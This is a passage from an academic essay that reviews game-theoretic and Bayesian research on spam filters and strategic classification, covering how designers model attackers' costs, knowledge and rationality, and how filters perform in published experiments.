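One of their remedies needs no budget. The designer merges each class of interchangeable words into a single feature. For example, the filter records only whether any word for money is present, so swapping one such word for another doesn't change the feature. This method often did better than Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 Stackelberg filters on the larger email collection, but it did rather poorly on the smaller one. The designer still has to know which words are interchangeable, but that is easier to find out than what a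 delivered message is worth to the attacker.

They also avoided specifying the attacker's goals separately by treating each malicious item in the training data as what its sender would ideally send if there were no filter. Economists would call this reading his preferences from his behaviour. But if the spammer had already disguised the message to get past an earlier filter, the model uses the disguised message as his ideal and measures every later cost from the wrong starting point.

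A filter can still work when its designer's model of the attacker is wrong. In their 2018 paper, Li and Vorobeychik propose a method that repeatedly generates attacks on a classifier and retrains it on them. They report that the method performed well in several experiments where the attacker did not behave as assumed.

### Budgets in place of payoffs

A zero-sum game assumes that the attacker wants to do harm, but the designer must still assume something about what evasion costs him. Without some limit, the attacker could turn every spam message into a perfect copy of a legitimate one, and no filter could work. Such a limit is itself a cost function. A budget of K deleted words, for example, assigns zero cost to the first K deletions and infinite cost to the next. Later limits on how far an attacker may alter an image work the same way.

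Brückner and colleagues included a filter of this kind in their comparison. They set its budget at 25 deletions per spam message, using the same hold-out procedure as for the weights. Because deletions carry no penalty and the model's spammer aims only to do harm, he used nearly all of them, deleting between 23.9 and 24.8 words from an average message in the four collections. He added none, because additions are not possible in the game, although real spammers did add words. Under the equilibrium model with the weight of 8, the spammer added between 8.6 and 24.3 words and deleted between 10.9 and 31.2, depending on the collection.

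The zero-sum version replaces two unknowns, the attacker's gain and his costs, with a single budget for changes and a list of permitted changes. This leaves the designer less to estimate, but if the budget is too low, attackers who exceed it can evade the filter, and if it is too high, the designer gives up accuracy to guard against messages that nobody will send. A spammer stops when further changes would cost him more than they bring in, so the right budget depends on the same gain and costs it was supposed to replace.

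### Measuring the spam business

All of these difficulties come from trying to infer the attacker's payoffs from his messages. A designer could instead measure the attacker's business directly, and two groups of researchers did much of this work.

For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues took control of a small part of Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some of its messages to lead to their own copy of an online pharmacy. The copy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and returned an error when they tried to pay. Over 26 days, about 350 million messages led to 28 attempted purchases, which averaged a little under $100 and totaled $2,731.88.

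That makes about $7.80 in sales per million messages. The researchers had also heard that spammers charged customers a little under $80 to send a million messages. At $80, this campaign would have cost about $28,000, ten times what it brought in. The researchers inferred that the people running Storm were probably sending the pharmacy spam for their own profit instead of selling the service at that price.

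For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam, visited the sites and placed more than a hundred orders to see who handled the payments. A handful of banks processed the payments for 95 per cent of the advertised medicines, counterfeit goods and software. A spammer can replace a lost domain name cheaply and at once, but a merchant who loses his bank needs more time and money to find another willing one. So a designer can measure or at least rank some of the attacker's costs, and the largest ones may have nothing to do with the wording of his messages.

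These studies partly answer the objection by showing that a spammer's revenue is observable and giving its order of magnitude. But the games also require two other quantities.

One quantity to estimate is the value of a message that gets past the filter. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of the pharmacy messages, which would put the figure at about $33 in sales per million accepted. The researchers could not count how many accepted messages reached an inbox rather than a spam folder. Sales are also not profit, and the sender often keeps only a commission.

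The other is the manipulation cost, which neither study set out to measure. Part of it is the sales lost when a disguise makes the advertisement less convincing. To measure that loss, someone would have to send disguised and undisguised versions and compare the orders. With 28 orders from 350 million messages, chance would shift the total by about five either way, so a disguise that put off one buyer in ten would go unnoticed.

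The rest of the cost is effort, and the low revenue per message suggests that this should be a fixed cost for each new template, rather than the usual 1 unit per word per message. Spammers write templates, and their software fills them in millions of times. Suppose that rewriting a template takes an hour of someone's time and costs $50. At $7.80 in revenue per million messages, the spammer recovers this after about 6.4 million messages. Whether he rewrites the template therefore depends on how many messages he expects to send before the filter starts catching the new wording.

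### Strategic classification and unknown costs

The assumption of a known cost survived the early spam games. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues built a new line of research on it in *Strategic Classification* (2016). Their typical attacker is someone applying for a loan or a university place, who changes whatever the decision rule looks at in order to be accepted. The designer publishes a classifier f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. A person with features x then picks the x′ that maximizes

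f(x′) − c(x, x′),

so nobody pays more than 2 to turn a rejection into an acceptance. This is a Stackelberg game with the designer as leader, and he knows the cost function c exactly.

For their main positive result, Hardt and colleagues assume that the cost of a change is the rating of the new position minus the rating of the old one, or zero if that is negative. Their algorithm accepts everyone whose new position is rated above a certain threshold. The cost function supplies these ratings as well as the safety margin, so a designer with the wrong cost function may rank people by the wrong thing.

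The harm done by a small error depends on the population. Suppose that acceptance is worth 20 to every applicant and that the lender believes raising a score by one point costs an applicant 1. Half of the applicants would repay a loan and have a true score of 60. The other half would not repay and have a true score of 59.5. If the lender is right about the cost, a threshold of 79.8 separates the groups perfectly, because reaching it costs the first group 19.8 and would cost the second 20.3, which is more than acceptance is worth. If a point actually costs 1.03, reaching the threshold would cost even the first group 20.4, so nobody does and the lender rejects everybody. If a point costs 0.97, the second group can reach the threshold for 19.7, and the lender accepts everybody. In both cases, an error of 3 per cent in the cost makes the lender misjudge half of the applicants.

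Now suppose the true scores are 60 and 50 and the threshold is 75. The lender makes no mistakes as long as a point costs between 0.80 and 1.33, so a 20 per cent error in its estimate of that cost does no harm.

In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024), Elan Rosenfeld and Nir Rosenfeld studied linear classifiers and people whose cost of changing their features depends on a weighted distance between the old features and the new ones. They proved that for any two different sets of weights, however close, there is a population for which each set has a classifier that makes no mistakes, but a classifier that is perfect under one set does no better than a coin toss under the other. This rules out any general guarantee that a nearly correct cost gives a nearly correct classifier. The population is constructed for the proof, though, and the theorem doesn't show how often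 real populations come close to it.

In these games everyone wants to be accepted, so misjudging the difficulty of evasion in either direction can be disastrous. But in a spam filter where only the spammer alters his mail, a designer who overestimates the difficulty leaves too small a margin and lets spam through, while one who underestimates it leaves too wide a margin and may block legitimate mail.

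Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld propose that the designer specify a range of possible costs and choose the classifier whose worst result over that range is least bad. The designer then doesn't need to know the exact cost, only a range that contains it, but a very wide range makes the classifier very cautious. Another option is to assign probabilities to the possible costs.

Their theorem also applies to a designer who cannot change the classifier after choosing it. Other researchers have studied designers who deploy a classifier, watch how people respond and adjust it. A mail provider can do this every day, while a lender may wait a year or more to find out who has stopped paying.

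## What happens when the attacker is neither fully informed nor fully rational?

A designer who knew exactly what a delivered message is worth to a spammer, and what every disguise costs him, still couldn't tell which disguise he will send. That also depends on what the spammer knows about the filter and how well he chooses. The early games settled both points by assumption, and it is easy to run together three claims that can fail separately:

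- The attacker knows the classifier, down to its weights and its threshold.
- Each player knows the other's payoffs.
- Each player plays a best response.

A spammer who buys a copy of a commercial filter can study it at leisure, even if its designer doesn't know what the spammer earns. Another spammer may know the filter just as well and still pad his messages out of habit. In the 2004 game, an attacker who has the finished filter can ignore the designer's utilities, because they affect him only through the filter. The designer, however, needs to know the attacker's payoffs and needs the attacker to act on them perfectly.

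Dalvi and colleagues called optimal play by the opponent "highly unrealistic" in their case, though their designer still assumes the attacker finds the lowest-cost disguise every time. Brückner and colleagues included full knowledge and rational play among their conditions for playing the equilibrium, and wrote that whether these conditions are adequate depends strongly on the application.

### Learning the filter by sending it mail

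Within a year, Lowd and Meek (2005) argued in *Adversarial Learning* that it was unrealistic to assume the attacker knows the classifier, since attackers usually have to learn about it from experience, observation and experiment. They then worked out how much an attacker could achieve through experiment alone.

Their attacker can submit any message and learn whether the filter blocks it, but he never sees the score. He starts with one blocked message and one that passes. He also has an ideal message, the one that would sell best, and a cost for each departure from it. He wants to find a passing message that costs little more than the cheapest one, without reconstructing the whole filter. The number of queries he needs should grow at a manageable rate as the number of features rises.

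Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can find a low-cost disguise by querying a linear filter, such as naive Bayes, which adds up a weight for each feature and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose first that the features can take any value, like the share of a message that a word makes up. The attacker takes a blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match a message that passes. When the verdict changes, he knows that the last feature he changed affects it. He adjusts that feature until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold, then moves each of the other features until the verdict changes again, which reveals their relative weights. If his costs add up feature by feature, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. He can get as close to the lowest possible cost as he likes by making more queries.

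Most spam filters of the time recorded only whether a word was present, which makes the attacker's task harder. Even finding out whether a particular word can ever change a verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. But the attacker doesn't need that information. He starts from the legitimate message and counts every difference between it and his ideal message as a change. He undoes any change he can without getting blocked, replaces pairs of changes with a single new one where he can, and stops when neither step is possible. If all changes have the same cost, he ends up with at most twice the minimum number of changes. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, it would contain a change that lowers the score at least as much as the two weakest changes in his current message together, so he could still make a swap.

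Lowd and Meek tested this method on two linear filters, one a naive Bayes model and the other a maximum entropy model, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The simulated spammer could use only words from a list. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
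| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the disguises had costs within 17 per cent of the minimum, and none exceeded it by more than 50 per cent. These figures exclude runs that could not begin because swapping words in the body of the email never changed the filter's classification. Such runs made up 16.3 per cent of those against naive Bayes and 27.6 per cent of those against the other filter. Lowd and Meek thought a real attacker could probably get around this by editing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

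So the objection that spammers don't know the filter is weaker than it appears, because a spammer with a test account and enough patience can find a disguise that costs little more than the one a fully informed spammer would choose. Vorobeychik and Li (2014) extended this point beyond linear filters in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*. They proved that if a designer can efficiently learn a type of classifier from labelled examples, an attacker who collects enough verdicts from a classifier of that type can efficiently learn to copy it. This is because the verdicts serve as labels, and at least one classifier of that type, the filter itself, fits them perfectly. But the theorem covers accuracy only on the kind of mail from which the attacker learned, so a copy that agrees with the filter on ordinary messages may still be wrong about the odd ones that a disguise produces.

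Nine thousand test messages would also be hard to send from one place, since operators such as Facebook block people who make many requests in a short time. The filter also has to stay the same while the spammer tests it, and Lowd and Meek left open whether what he learns about a frequently retrained filter today would be useful tomorrow. However, they designed their method to be easy to analyse, not to save queries, and they expected an attacker who knew something about email to need far fewer queries.

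The attacker starts with a message that passes the filter, then spends thousands of queries, most of his total, lowering its cost by bringing it closer to his ideal message. A spammer who settles for a higher-cost disguise can stop much sooner. Poor information therefore need not keep him out, but it may leave him with a disguise that isn't the lowest-cost one, which matters a great deal to a designer who has assumed that it will be.

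A designer can make copying harder by switching between two filters at random. Vorobeychik and Li showed that the attacker's best copy is then wrong on a share of messages equal to

Δ · min(p, 1 − p),

where Δ is the share of messages on which the two filters disagree and p is the probability of using the first. If they disagree on 10 per cent of messages and the designer tosses a fair coin, the copy is wrong on 5 per cent. In experiments on email, this protection faded as the filters learned from more examples, because they became more alike.

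### Does the attacker see the filter before he acts?

The attacker in Lowd and Meek's work experiments on a filter that already exists. This fits a Stackelberg game in which the designer moves first, the order that Brückner and Scheffer chose in 2011. A year later, Brückner and colleagues wrote that it is usually pessimistic to assume the attacker has full information about the filter, since mail providers and credit card companies don't publish full documentation of their security measures. The query results suggest that this assumption is less pessimistic than it sounds, at least for a filter that changes slowly.

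In the simultaneous game, the attacker doesn't see the filter, so he has to work out what it will be, and for that he needs to know the designer's cost function. He doesn't need to know it in the Stackelberg game, because he can see the filter before he responds. By probing a filter he can learn which messages it blocks, but not directly how the designer weighs a lost newsletter against a delivered advertisement. The work on queries therefore supports the Stackelberg assumption about knowledge much more than the simultaneous one. Brückner and colleagues thought that repeated rounds of the simultaneous game were a better model when the designer can add the attacker's latest messages to the training data and update the filter.

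*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* points out that the police in games like ARMOR's may be unsure how much of their patrols an attacker has seen. In a class of patrol games that includes ARMOR's, this uncertainty matters little, because the best strategy against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. The result can fail when one attacker can hit several targets. For games in which the order of moves matters, Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr's *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* makes the uncertainty about what the attacker can see part of the game.

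### Adding a fourth word

In the three-word example, the revised filter of 2004 is designed for a spammer who adds exactly three innocent words, which leave his message 0.5 below the threshold. A spammer who is unsure where the threshold is, or who sends the same template to several providers and wants a margin, might add four. His message would then score 1.5 below the threshold.

The revised filter's estimate of how often spammers send a message x′ counts both other spam disguised as x′ and x′ itself, if a spammer would send it unaltered. Only the disguised spam makes the revised filter treat messages that the plain filter would pass as more likely to be spam. To work out which messages a spammer might disguise as x′, Dalvi and colleagues proved that if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise for some spam message, undoing any one of the changes must bring the score back above the threshold. Otherwise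 the spammer could have left out that change and disguised the message at lower cost.

The condition holds with three added words. With four, removing one raises the score only from −1.5 to −0.5, which is still innocent. The message with four added words is therefore not the optimal disguise of any message, so the disguise part is zero. That leaves only the plain filter's estimate, which classifies the message as innocent, so the revised filter lets it through.

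This follows from the equations of Dalvi and colleagues, who did not report an experiment with such a spammer. It also holds only if no other word in the message lowers the score by more than 1.5. If one did, removing it would raise the score above the threshold, and the filter might treat that word as one the spammer had added.

Against the plain filter, adding a fourth word is a small mistake that lowers the spammer's payoff by 1. Against the revised filter, which may block the three-word message, the extra word can turn a loss of 3 into a payoff of 16. A spammer who had heard about the revised filter would add the word deliberately. The correction therefore fails against an attacker who is slightly careless or slightly better informed, and works best against one who makes no mistakes and doesn't know that the filter has changed.

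Ignorance of the filter doesn't necessarily lead to this result. Lowd and Meek's method removes every unnecessary change, so undoing any one of those that remain gets the message blocked, even when the disguise costs more than the minimum. That would still give the revised filter some basis for flagging these disguises, but it misses the spammer who leaves unnecessary words in. A designer could allow for this spammer by spreading probability over longer disguises instead of putting all of it on the lowest-cost one. The Bayesian models also spread probability, though in other ways.

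### How people tried to get past a filter

The early papers had no data on how often real attackers leave unnecessary changes in. Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, complained that no model of evasion was based on how actual spammers behaved. They couldn't recruit enough spammers for an experiment, so they paid 265 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to take part instead.

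Each participant had 20 attempts to rewrite a spam or phishing email so that it would pass a naive Bayes filter while staying close to the original. After each attempt, they learned whether the message had passed and, if it had, its score for closeness. Their best score determined their pay, between $1 and $5 per task. Nobody told them in advance how the filter or the scoring worked.

The filter blocked 77 per cent of the attempts. Participants got better at passing over time, but the scores of the messages that passed showed little sign of improvement. This is a problem for a filter designed to detect the lowest-cost disguise, since participants weren't learning to find it. It isn't clear how much of this was due to poor choices and how much to poor information, because they had to work out the scoring rule as well as the filter.

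Other behaviour was also hard to reconcile with careful optimisation. After several blocked attempts in a row, participants spent less time on the next one, although they had more reason to think about it. Less than 3 per cent of their edits were synonyms, while more than 45 per cent were changes of one or two letters. The synonym rule that Dalvi and colleagues used in 2004 would have covered almost none of these edits.

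In some tasks, the filter reversed one verdict in ten at random, and the share of blocked attempts rose five points to 82 per cent. Had the participants written the same messages as before, the reversals would have lowered the share to about 72 per cent, because most of the reversed verdicts would have been blocks. Without the reversals, the filter must have been blocking about 90 per cent of what they wrote, so the misleading feedback had made them much worse at the task. Noisy verdicts would slow a fully rational attacker's learning too, but Ke and colleagues found that each reversal also hurt performance on later attempts. A mail provider couldn't copy this treatment exactly, since reversing a tenth of all verdicts would block about a tenth of legitimate mail. Ke and colleagues accepted that any noise has to be weighed against lost accuracy.

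The participants had 20 attempts and at most a few dollars at stake. Professional spammers can keep trying for months, reuse what works and buy help, so they probably come closer to the optimal disguise than the participants did. The experiment is better evidence of how people learn from a filter's responses than of how well spammers evade filters.

### Play that never settles

Perfect choices in every round don't guarantee an equilibrium either. In another experiment, Dalvi and colleagues let the two players keep responding to each other. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and planned the lowest-cost disguises against that model. The spammer was therefore an uninformed attacker who learned from recorded classifications rather than by choosing test messages. The designer then computed a response.

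When each added word cost the spammer 1, the designer's average utility alternated between two values and the game never reached an equilibrium. The spammer added the words that looked most innocent. Those words then appeared in so much spam that the next model no longer treated them as innocent, so he switched to others. Once he stopped using the first set, it looked innocent again, and he went back to it.

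The revised filter did much better than the plain one in every round, so the designer gained from anticipating the spammer even though play never settled. But an equilibrium would have predicted this spammer's behaviour poorly. Both players looked only one move ahead, and a designer who remembered the round before last would have expected the old words to return. The simulated spammer never realised that he was facing anything other than naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues defended this simplification by showing that the models he learned performed about as well as the filters he was copying.

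### A guarantee that needs no prediction

A designer who plays minimax doesn't have to predict the attacker's choice at all. Let L(w, a) be the designer's loss when he uses classifier w and the attacker takes action a, and let A be the set of actions that the designer considers possible. The minimax classifier w* is the one whose largest loss over A is smallest. Call that loss V. Then for every action a in A,

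L(w*, a) ≤ max L(w*, a′) over all a′ in A = V.

This argument doesn't depend on the attacker's payoffs, knowledge or skill. The designer's loss can't exceed V as long as the attacker stays within A, whether he is greedy, confused or acting at random. If A contains only deletions, though, the guarantee doesn't cover a spammer who adds words. The designer computes V from his training mail, so the guarantee applies to new mail only as far as that mail resembles the training mail.

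In a Stackelberg game that isn't zero-sum, the designer picks the classifier that minimizes his loss when the attacker plays his best response. He ignores the attacker's other actions, even though some might hurt him far more, because they would give the attacker a lower payoff. Suppose a spammer sends 100 messages and earns 1 for each that passes. Adding words to all of them costs him 2, and rewriting his template costs him 55. The designer has two filters and wants to let through as little spam as possible.

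| | Spammer adds words | Spammer rewrites the template |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 10 pass; he nets 8 | 60 pass; he nets 5 |
| Filter B | 30 pass; he nets 28 | 30 pass; he nets −25 |

Adding words gives the spammer a higher payoff than rewriting his template against either filter, and filter A works better against added words. Filter A is therefore both the Stackelberg and the Nash solution, and the designer expects 10 messages to pass. If the spammer rewrites his template anyway, 60 pass. He might do so because he has misjudged his costs, or because the designer has misjudged them and rewriting actually costs 45. A minimax designer would choose filter B, which never lets more than 30 through. In a zero-sum game, the attacker can't hurt the designer more by departing from his best response, because that response is by definition the action that hurts the designer most.

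Dalvi and colleagues wrote that standard game theory gives no guidance on how to play when the opponent doesn't play optimally. This is a fair criticism of Nash and Stackelberg solutions outside the zero-sum case, but not of game theory in general, because a minimax strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does.

In the example, the drawback of the guarantee is that filter B lets through 20 more messages whenever the spammer does what the designer expected. For this reason, Brückner and colleagues considered minimax overly pessimistic when the players' interests aren't exactly opposed. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vorobeychik grants that maximising the designer's error is only a proxy for what attackers want, but he thinks it has been an effective way to make progress.

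The further real attackers fall short of the worst case, the more a designer gives up unnecessarily by preparing for it. Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, used the data from the Mechanical Turk experiment and found people significantly less effective than the automated attacks they had tried earlier. They concluded that automated attacks probably overestimate the risk in many settings. Part of the gap must come from a difference in information, since the algorithms worked from the filter's own scoring function and the people had only 20 verdicts to go on.

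Li and colleagues also tried an approach between predicting a perfect attacker and preparing for the worst one. They generated disguised spam from a model of how the participants had edited their emails, then retrained a filter on that spam. The retrained filter caught more of the messages that participants had written than an ordinary filter did. This approach requires records of real people trying to get past a filter, and the test used only ten original emails.

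## Can probabilities about the attacker replace exact knowledge of him?

A designer who has no records of real attackers can still judge which kinds of attacker are likely. In the example of the two filters, filter A let 10 messages through if the spammer added words and 60 if he rewrote his template, while filter B let 30 through either way. Filter A is the better choice if the chance of a rewrite is below 40 per cent. The designer can estimate that chance from what he believes about the spammer's costs. Against filter A, the spammer does better by rewriting if it costs him less than 52. If the designer thinks the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 45 and 65, the chance of a rewrite is 35 per cent, and he should expect 27.5 messages to get past filter A.

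The defender no longer needs to know the attacker's exact cost, but he does need a sensible range for it. If he had put the cost between 40 and 60, the chance of a rewrite would be 60 per cent, filter A would let through 40 messages on average, and he should choose filter B.

A prior is a probability distribution that someone chooses before seeing the evidence. Researchers have used priors about the attacker in games that both players solve and in forecasts that only the designer makes.

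### A prior over the attacker's costs

Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, put a prior on the parameters of the attacker's goal. Their model is a regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. For email, the number can serve as a spam score. The designer chooses a list of weights w, and a message x gets the score w·x. The attacker has a target score z for each message and sends the altered version x′ that minimises

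c · (w·x′ − z)² + |x′ − x|².

The first term is his loss from missing the target and the second is the manipulation cost. The number c is how much the target matters to him compared with the cost. He knows c, but the designer has only a prior over it.

The attacker's best response changes the message's score from s to

(s + c|w|² · z) / (1 + c|w|²),

a weighted average of the original score and his target. Suppose that |w|² is 1, the spam scores 1 and the target is 0. An attacker with c = 0.25 gets the score down to 0.8, and one with c = 4 gets it down to 0.2. If the designer thinks these two attackers are equally likely, he expects an average score of 0.5. If he replaced his prior with its mean, 2.125, he would expect 0.32 and would overestimate how far the average message moves.

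At the Bayesian equilibrium, the designer chooses the weights that minimise his expected loss over the prior, given what each possible attacker would send. Each possible attacker minimises his own cost, given those weights. If the prior puts all its probability on one value of c, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. Großhans and colleagues found conditions under which exactly one Bayesian equilibrium exists, and compared the designer's equilibrium strategy with the Nash strategy, minimax and ordinary linear regression.

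Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, attribute the limited use of these games to computational difficulties. They also point out that the 2013 conditions covered only quadratic costs like the one above, and so excluded the logistic loss common in spam filtering, and that nobody had proved that the 2013 algorithm reaches the equilibrium. They proved that a unique equilibrium exists for a wider class of smooth, convex costs if the game is "strictly monotone". Roughly, this means that as both players move from one pair of strategies towards another, each further step becomes more costly to them on balance, which rules out a second equilibrium.

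They also supplied two algorithms that provably converge. One is for priors with a limited number of attacker types. The designer has to work out every type's version of every email, so 500 emails, 54 features and ten types give 270,054 unknowns. The algorithm updates one randomly chosen type at each step, so a step takes no longer with a hundred types than with ten.

Guo and colleagues ran their experiment on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails. In each of ten repetitions, they drew 500 emails for training and another 500 for testing, and they tried three families of prior with different means and spreads. The Nash filter, which used only the prior's mean, had a fairly low error when the prior was narrow but did badly when it was wide. So did ridge regression, a standard linear method that ignores the attacker. Their Bayesian method did better than both of these and the 2013 algorithm.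 The example above suggests that the spread matters because the mean becomes a worse substitute for the full prior as the prior widens.

This is limited evidence for the extension, because the experiment used quadratic costs, which the 2013 theory already covered. Guo and colleagues left tests of the two new algorithms for later. They used a third method, which works out the attacker's reply to every candidate filter and then picks the best filter, as a Stackelberg leader would. In a simultaneous game, the designer would take the attacker's action as fixed, so part of the method's advantage may come from the order of play. The experiment also drew the attacker's values of c from the designer's prior, so it can't show what happens when that prior is wrong.

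The attacker also needs to know what the designer believes about him, because he can't see the filter and it depends on the designer's prior. John Harsanyi's classic theory of Bayesian games, published in 1967, assumes that all players know the prior and know that the others know it. But a spammer is hardly more likely to know a mail provider's beliefs about spammers than the provider's costs.

### Forecasting the attack

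Adversarial risk analysis gives up the equilibrium and advises only one player. The designer treats the attacker's action as an uncertain event and estimates its probability by solving the attacker's problem many times with different guesses about him. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied this to the 2004 game of Dalvi and colleagues. Their method has five steps:

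1. The designer trains a naive Bayes filter on mail that he assumes nobody has tampered with. This tells him how common spam is and how often each message x occurs among spam, P(x | +), and among legitimate mail, P(x | −).
2. He writes down the attacker's problem. For each possible alteration of a spam message, the attacker's expected utility is p · u(caught) + (1 − p) · u(passed). Both utilities include the cost of the alteration, and p is the attacker's own estimate of the chance that the filter will block the result.
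3. The designer doesn't know the utilities or p, so he draws values for them from his priors.
4. He works out the attacker's best alteration for that draw, then repeats the draw, say 1,000 times. The share of draws in which the attacker does best by turning x into x′ is the estimated probability q(x → x′).
5. When a message x′ arrives, he adds up the spam messages that it could have been, P(x′ | +) = Σ q(x → x′) · P(x | +), and picks the class with the higher expected utility.

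In the 2004 game, every q was either 0 or 1. Suppose instead that the spammer in the three-word example adds three words in 700 of the 1,000 draws, adds a fourth for safety in 200 and sends the message unchanged in 100. The designer then gives these versions weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The four-word message, which got past the revised filter of 2004, now counts as somewhat suspicious, and so does the unchanged one.

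### The experiment with one added word

Naveiro and colleagues also used Spambase, which contains 1,813 spam emails. They recorded only whether each of 54 words was present, trained on three quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this for 100 random splits. The simulated spammer could add at most one word. He gained 5 if the message passed and lost 5 if the filter caught it, and adding a word reduced his payoff by 0.5. In the main test, he also knew the true chance that the filter would block each version.

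One added word was enough to do a lot of damage to an ordinary filter. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, in *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, report that naive Bayes classified 88.6 per cent of the emails correctly before the attack and 76.1 per cent after it. The share of spam it missed rose from 19 to 50 per cent. The filter based on adversarial risk analysis classified 91.9 per cent of the attacked mail correctly, missed 17.7 per cent of the spam and blocked 1.9 per cent of the legitimate mail. Naive Bayes blocked about 7 per cent. (Some of the tables have 68 per cent, which doesn't fit the accuracy beside it and is probably a misprint.)

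The new filter did better on attacked mail than naive Bayes did on untouched mail, mainly because it blocked fewer legitimate messages. Naveiro and colleagues explain that the spammer's cost per word is so low that he rarely sends a message unaltered, so a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably legitimate. The revised filter of 2004 relied on the same reasoning. This reasoning holds only if every spammer reacts to the filter, as they all did in the simulation.

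Naveiro and colleagues then gave the spammer mistaken beliefs about his chances of being caught. They compared their filter with a game-theoretic one that treated those beliefs as known and fixed. When they drew the spammer's actual beliefs from beta distributions (a family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1) centred on the assumed values, their filter's accuracy stayed above 0.89 for every combination of assumed and actual spread. When they instead added uniformly distributed errors to his beliefs, it stayed above 0.87.

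When the spammer's beliefs were close to the assumed ones, the fixed-belief filter did about as well as the filter that allowed for a spread of beliefs. It did better if the designer was overcautious and made that spread wide. The fixed-belief filter lost accuracy as the spammer's beliefs moved away from the assumed ones.

### Where the priors come from

These tests changed the spammer's beliefs but not his payoffs, which the designer knew almost exactly. The designer's priors for the gain and the loss each had a mean of 5, the true value, and a standard deviation of only 0.1. His prior for the cost of a word ranged from 0.4 to 0.6, and the true cost was 0.5.

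A wrong assumption about the spammer's payoffs probably matters less in this test than it seems. Because every word costs the same and he can add only one, his payoffs affect only whether he adds a word, and he chooses which word based on his beliefs. A wrong payoff would do more harm if he could choose how many words to add.

The errors in the attacker's beliefs were also centred on the designer's assumption, so they tended to cancel out over many messages. Errors don't cancel out this way when the designer is consistently wrong. In the example with the two filters, moving the whole range of costs down by 5 reversed the choice, and widening the range might not have corrected it.

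Mathematical convenience can shape a prior too. Naveiro and colleagues centred the prior for the spammer's estimate of being caught on the designer's probability that the message was spam, and they limited its spread so that it could not concentrate at both 0 and 1. If the designer thinks a message is 90 per cent likely to be spam, the widest prior under this rule gives only about one chance in 500 that the spammer puts his chance of being caught below 50 per cent, which hardly allows for a spammer who is guessing. The test with uniform errors did not follow this rule, so it is better evidence about badly informed spammers, although such spammers also choose worse words and are easier to stop.

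Observing the attacker could in principle correct a bad prior. Naveiro and colleagues suggest, as future work, that a designer who plays repeatedly could learn the attacker's utilities and beliefs from his behaviour. But if two kinds of spammer would send the same messages, seeing those messages doesn't change the designer's probabilities for the two. Estimating a single fixed cost from old mail has the same problem.

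Priors over payoffs also don't change which alterations a model allows. However wide its priors, a model in which the spammer can only add words from a list assigns zero probability to the one- and two-letter changes that participants in Ke and colleagues' study made so often.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Naveiro and colleagues consider p, the attacker's estimate of what the filter will do with a message, the hardest quantity to assess. The filter's decision depends on how likely the designer thinks the attacker was to send that message. To estimate p well, the attacker therefore has to consider what the designer believes about him, which includes what the designer believes about his estimate, and so on without end.

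Assuming common knowledge removes this regress by fixing what everyone believes. Without that assumption, the designer has to stop at some level. Naveiro and colleagues recommend the level where he has no more information, with a prior there that favours no particular answer. In the experiment, they stopped almost immediately. To centre their prior for p, they counted every spam message that one added word could turn into x′, as if all those messages had become x′. This leaves out the spammer's choice between words, which the model is meant to predict.

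Another way to stop is "level-k" thinking, which *Contributions to Large Scale Bayesian Inference and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Gallego Alcalá, 2021) applies to programs that learn by trial and error while an opponent interferes. A level-0 player ignores the opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 player, and so on. The plain filter of 2004 is at level 0, the spammer at level 1 and the revised filter at level 2. The spammer who adds a fourth word because he has heard about the revised filter is at level 3. A designer can assign probabilities to several levels, but his model still leaves out an opponent one level above the highest.

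The regress matters less if the attacker can learn the filter by sending it trial messages, because the designer can then centre his prior for p on the filter's actual behaviour. It is more serious if the filter changes too often to learn by testing.

### The number of possible attacks

To classify one message, the designer has to consider every original it might have come from and every alteration of each original that the attacker might have preferred. Without restrictions, n yes-or-no features allow 2ⁿ possible versions of a message, which is about 18 quadrillion if the features record whether each of 54 words appears.

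Limiting the spammer to one added word makes the problem manageable. A message that contains ten of the 54 words could have come from any of 11 originals. With 1,000 draws for each original and about 46 options per draw, the designer compares roughly half a million options to classify one email. If the spammer may add two words, the number rises to about 60 million.

Naveiro and colleagues suggest several ways to save time. The designer can sample some of the possible originals instead of going through all of them. With half of the originals, accuracy fell only from 91.9 to 90.5 per cent, and the median email took half as long. With a tenth, accuracy fell to 84.1 per cent, which was still better than naive Bayes. The designer can also stop sampling as soon as the evidence for spam is strong enough, but this only applies to messages that the filter is about to block, so a legitimate message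 always takes the full sample. Finally, he can run the simulations in parallel, which made the calculation almost five times faster on a 16-core processor.

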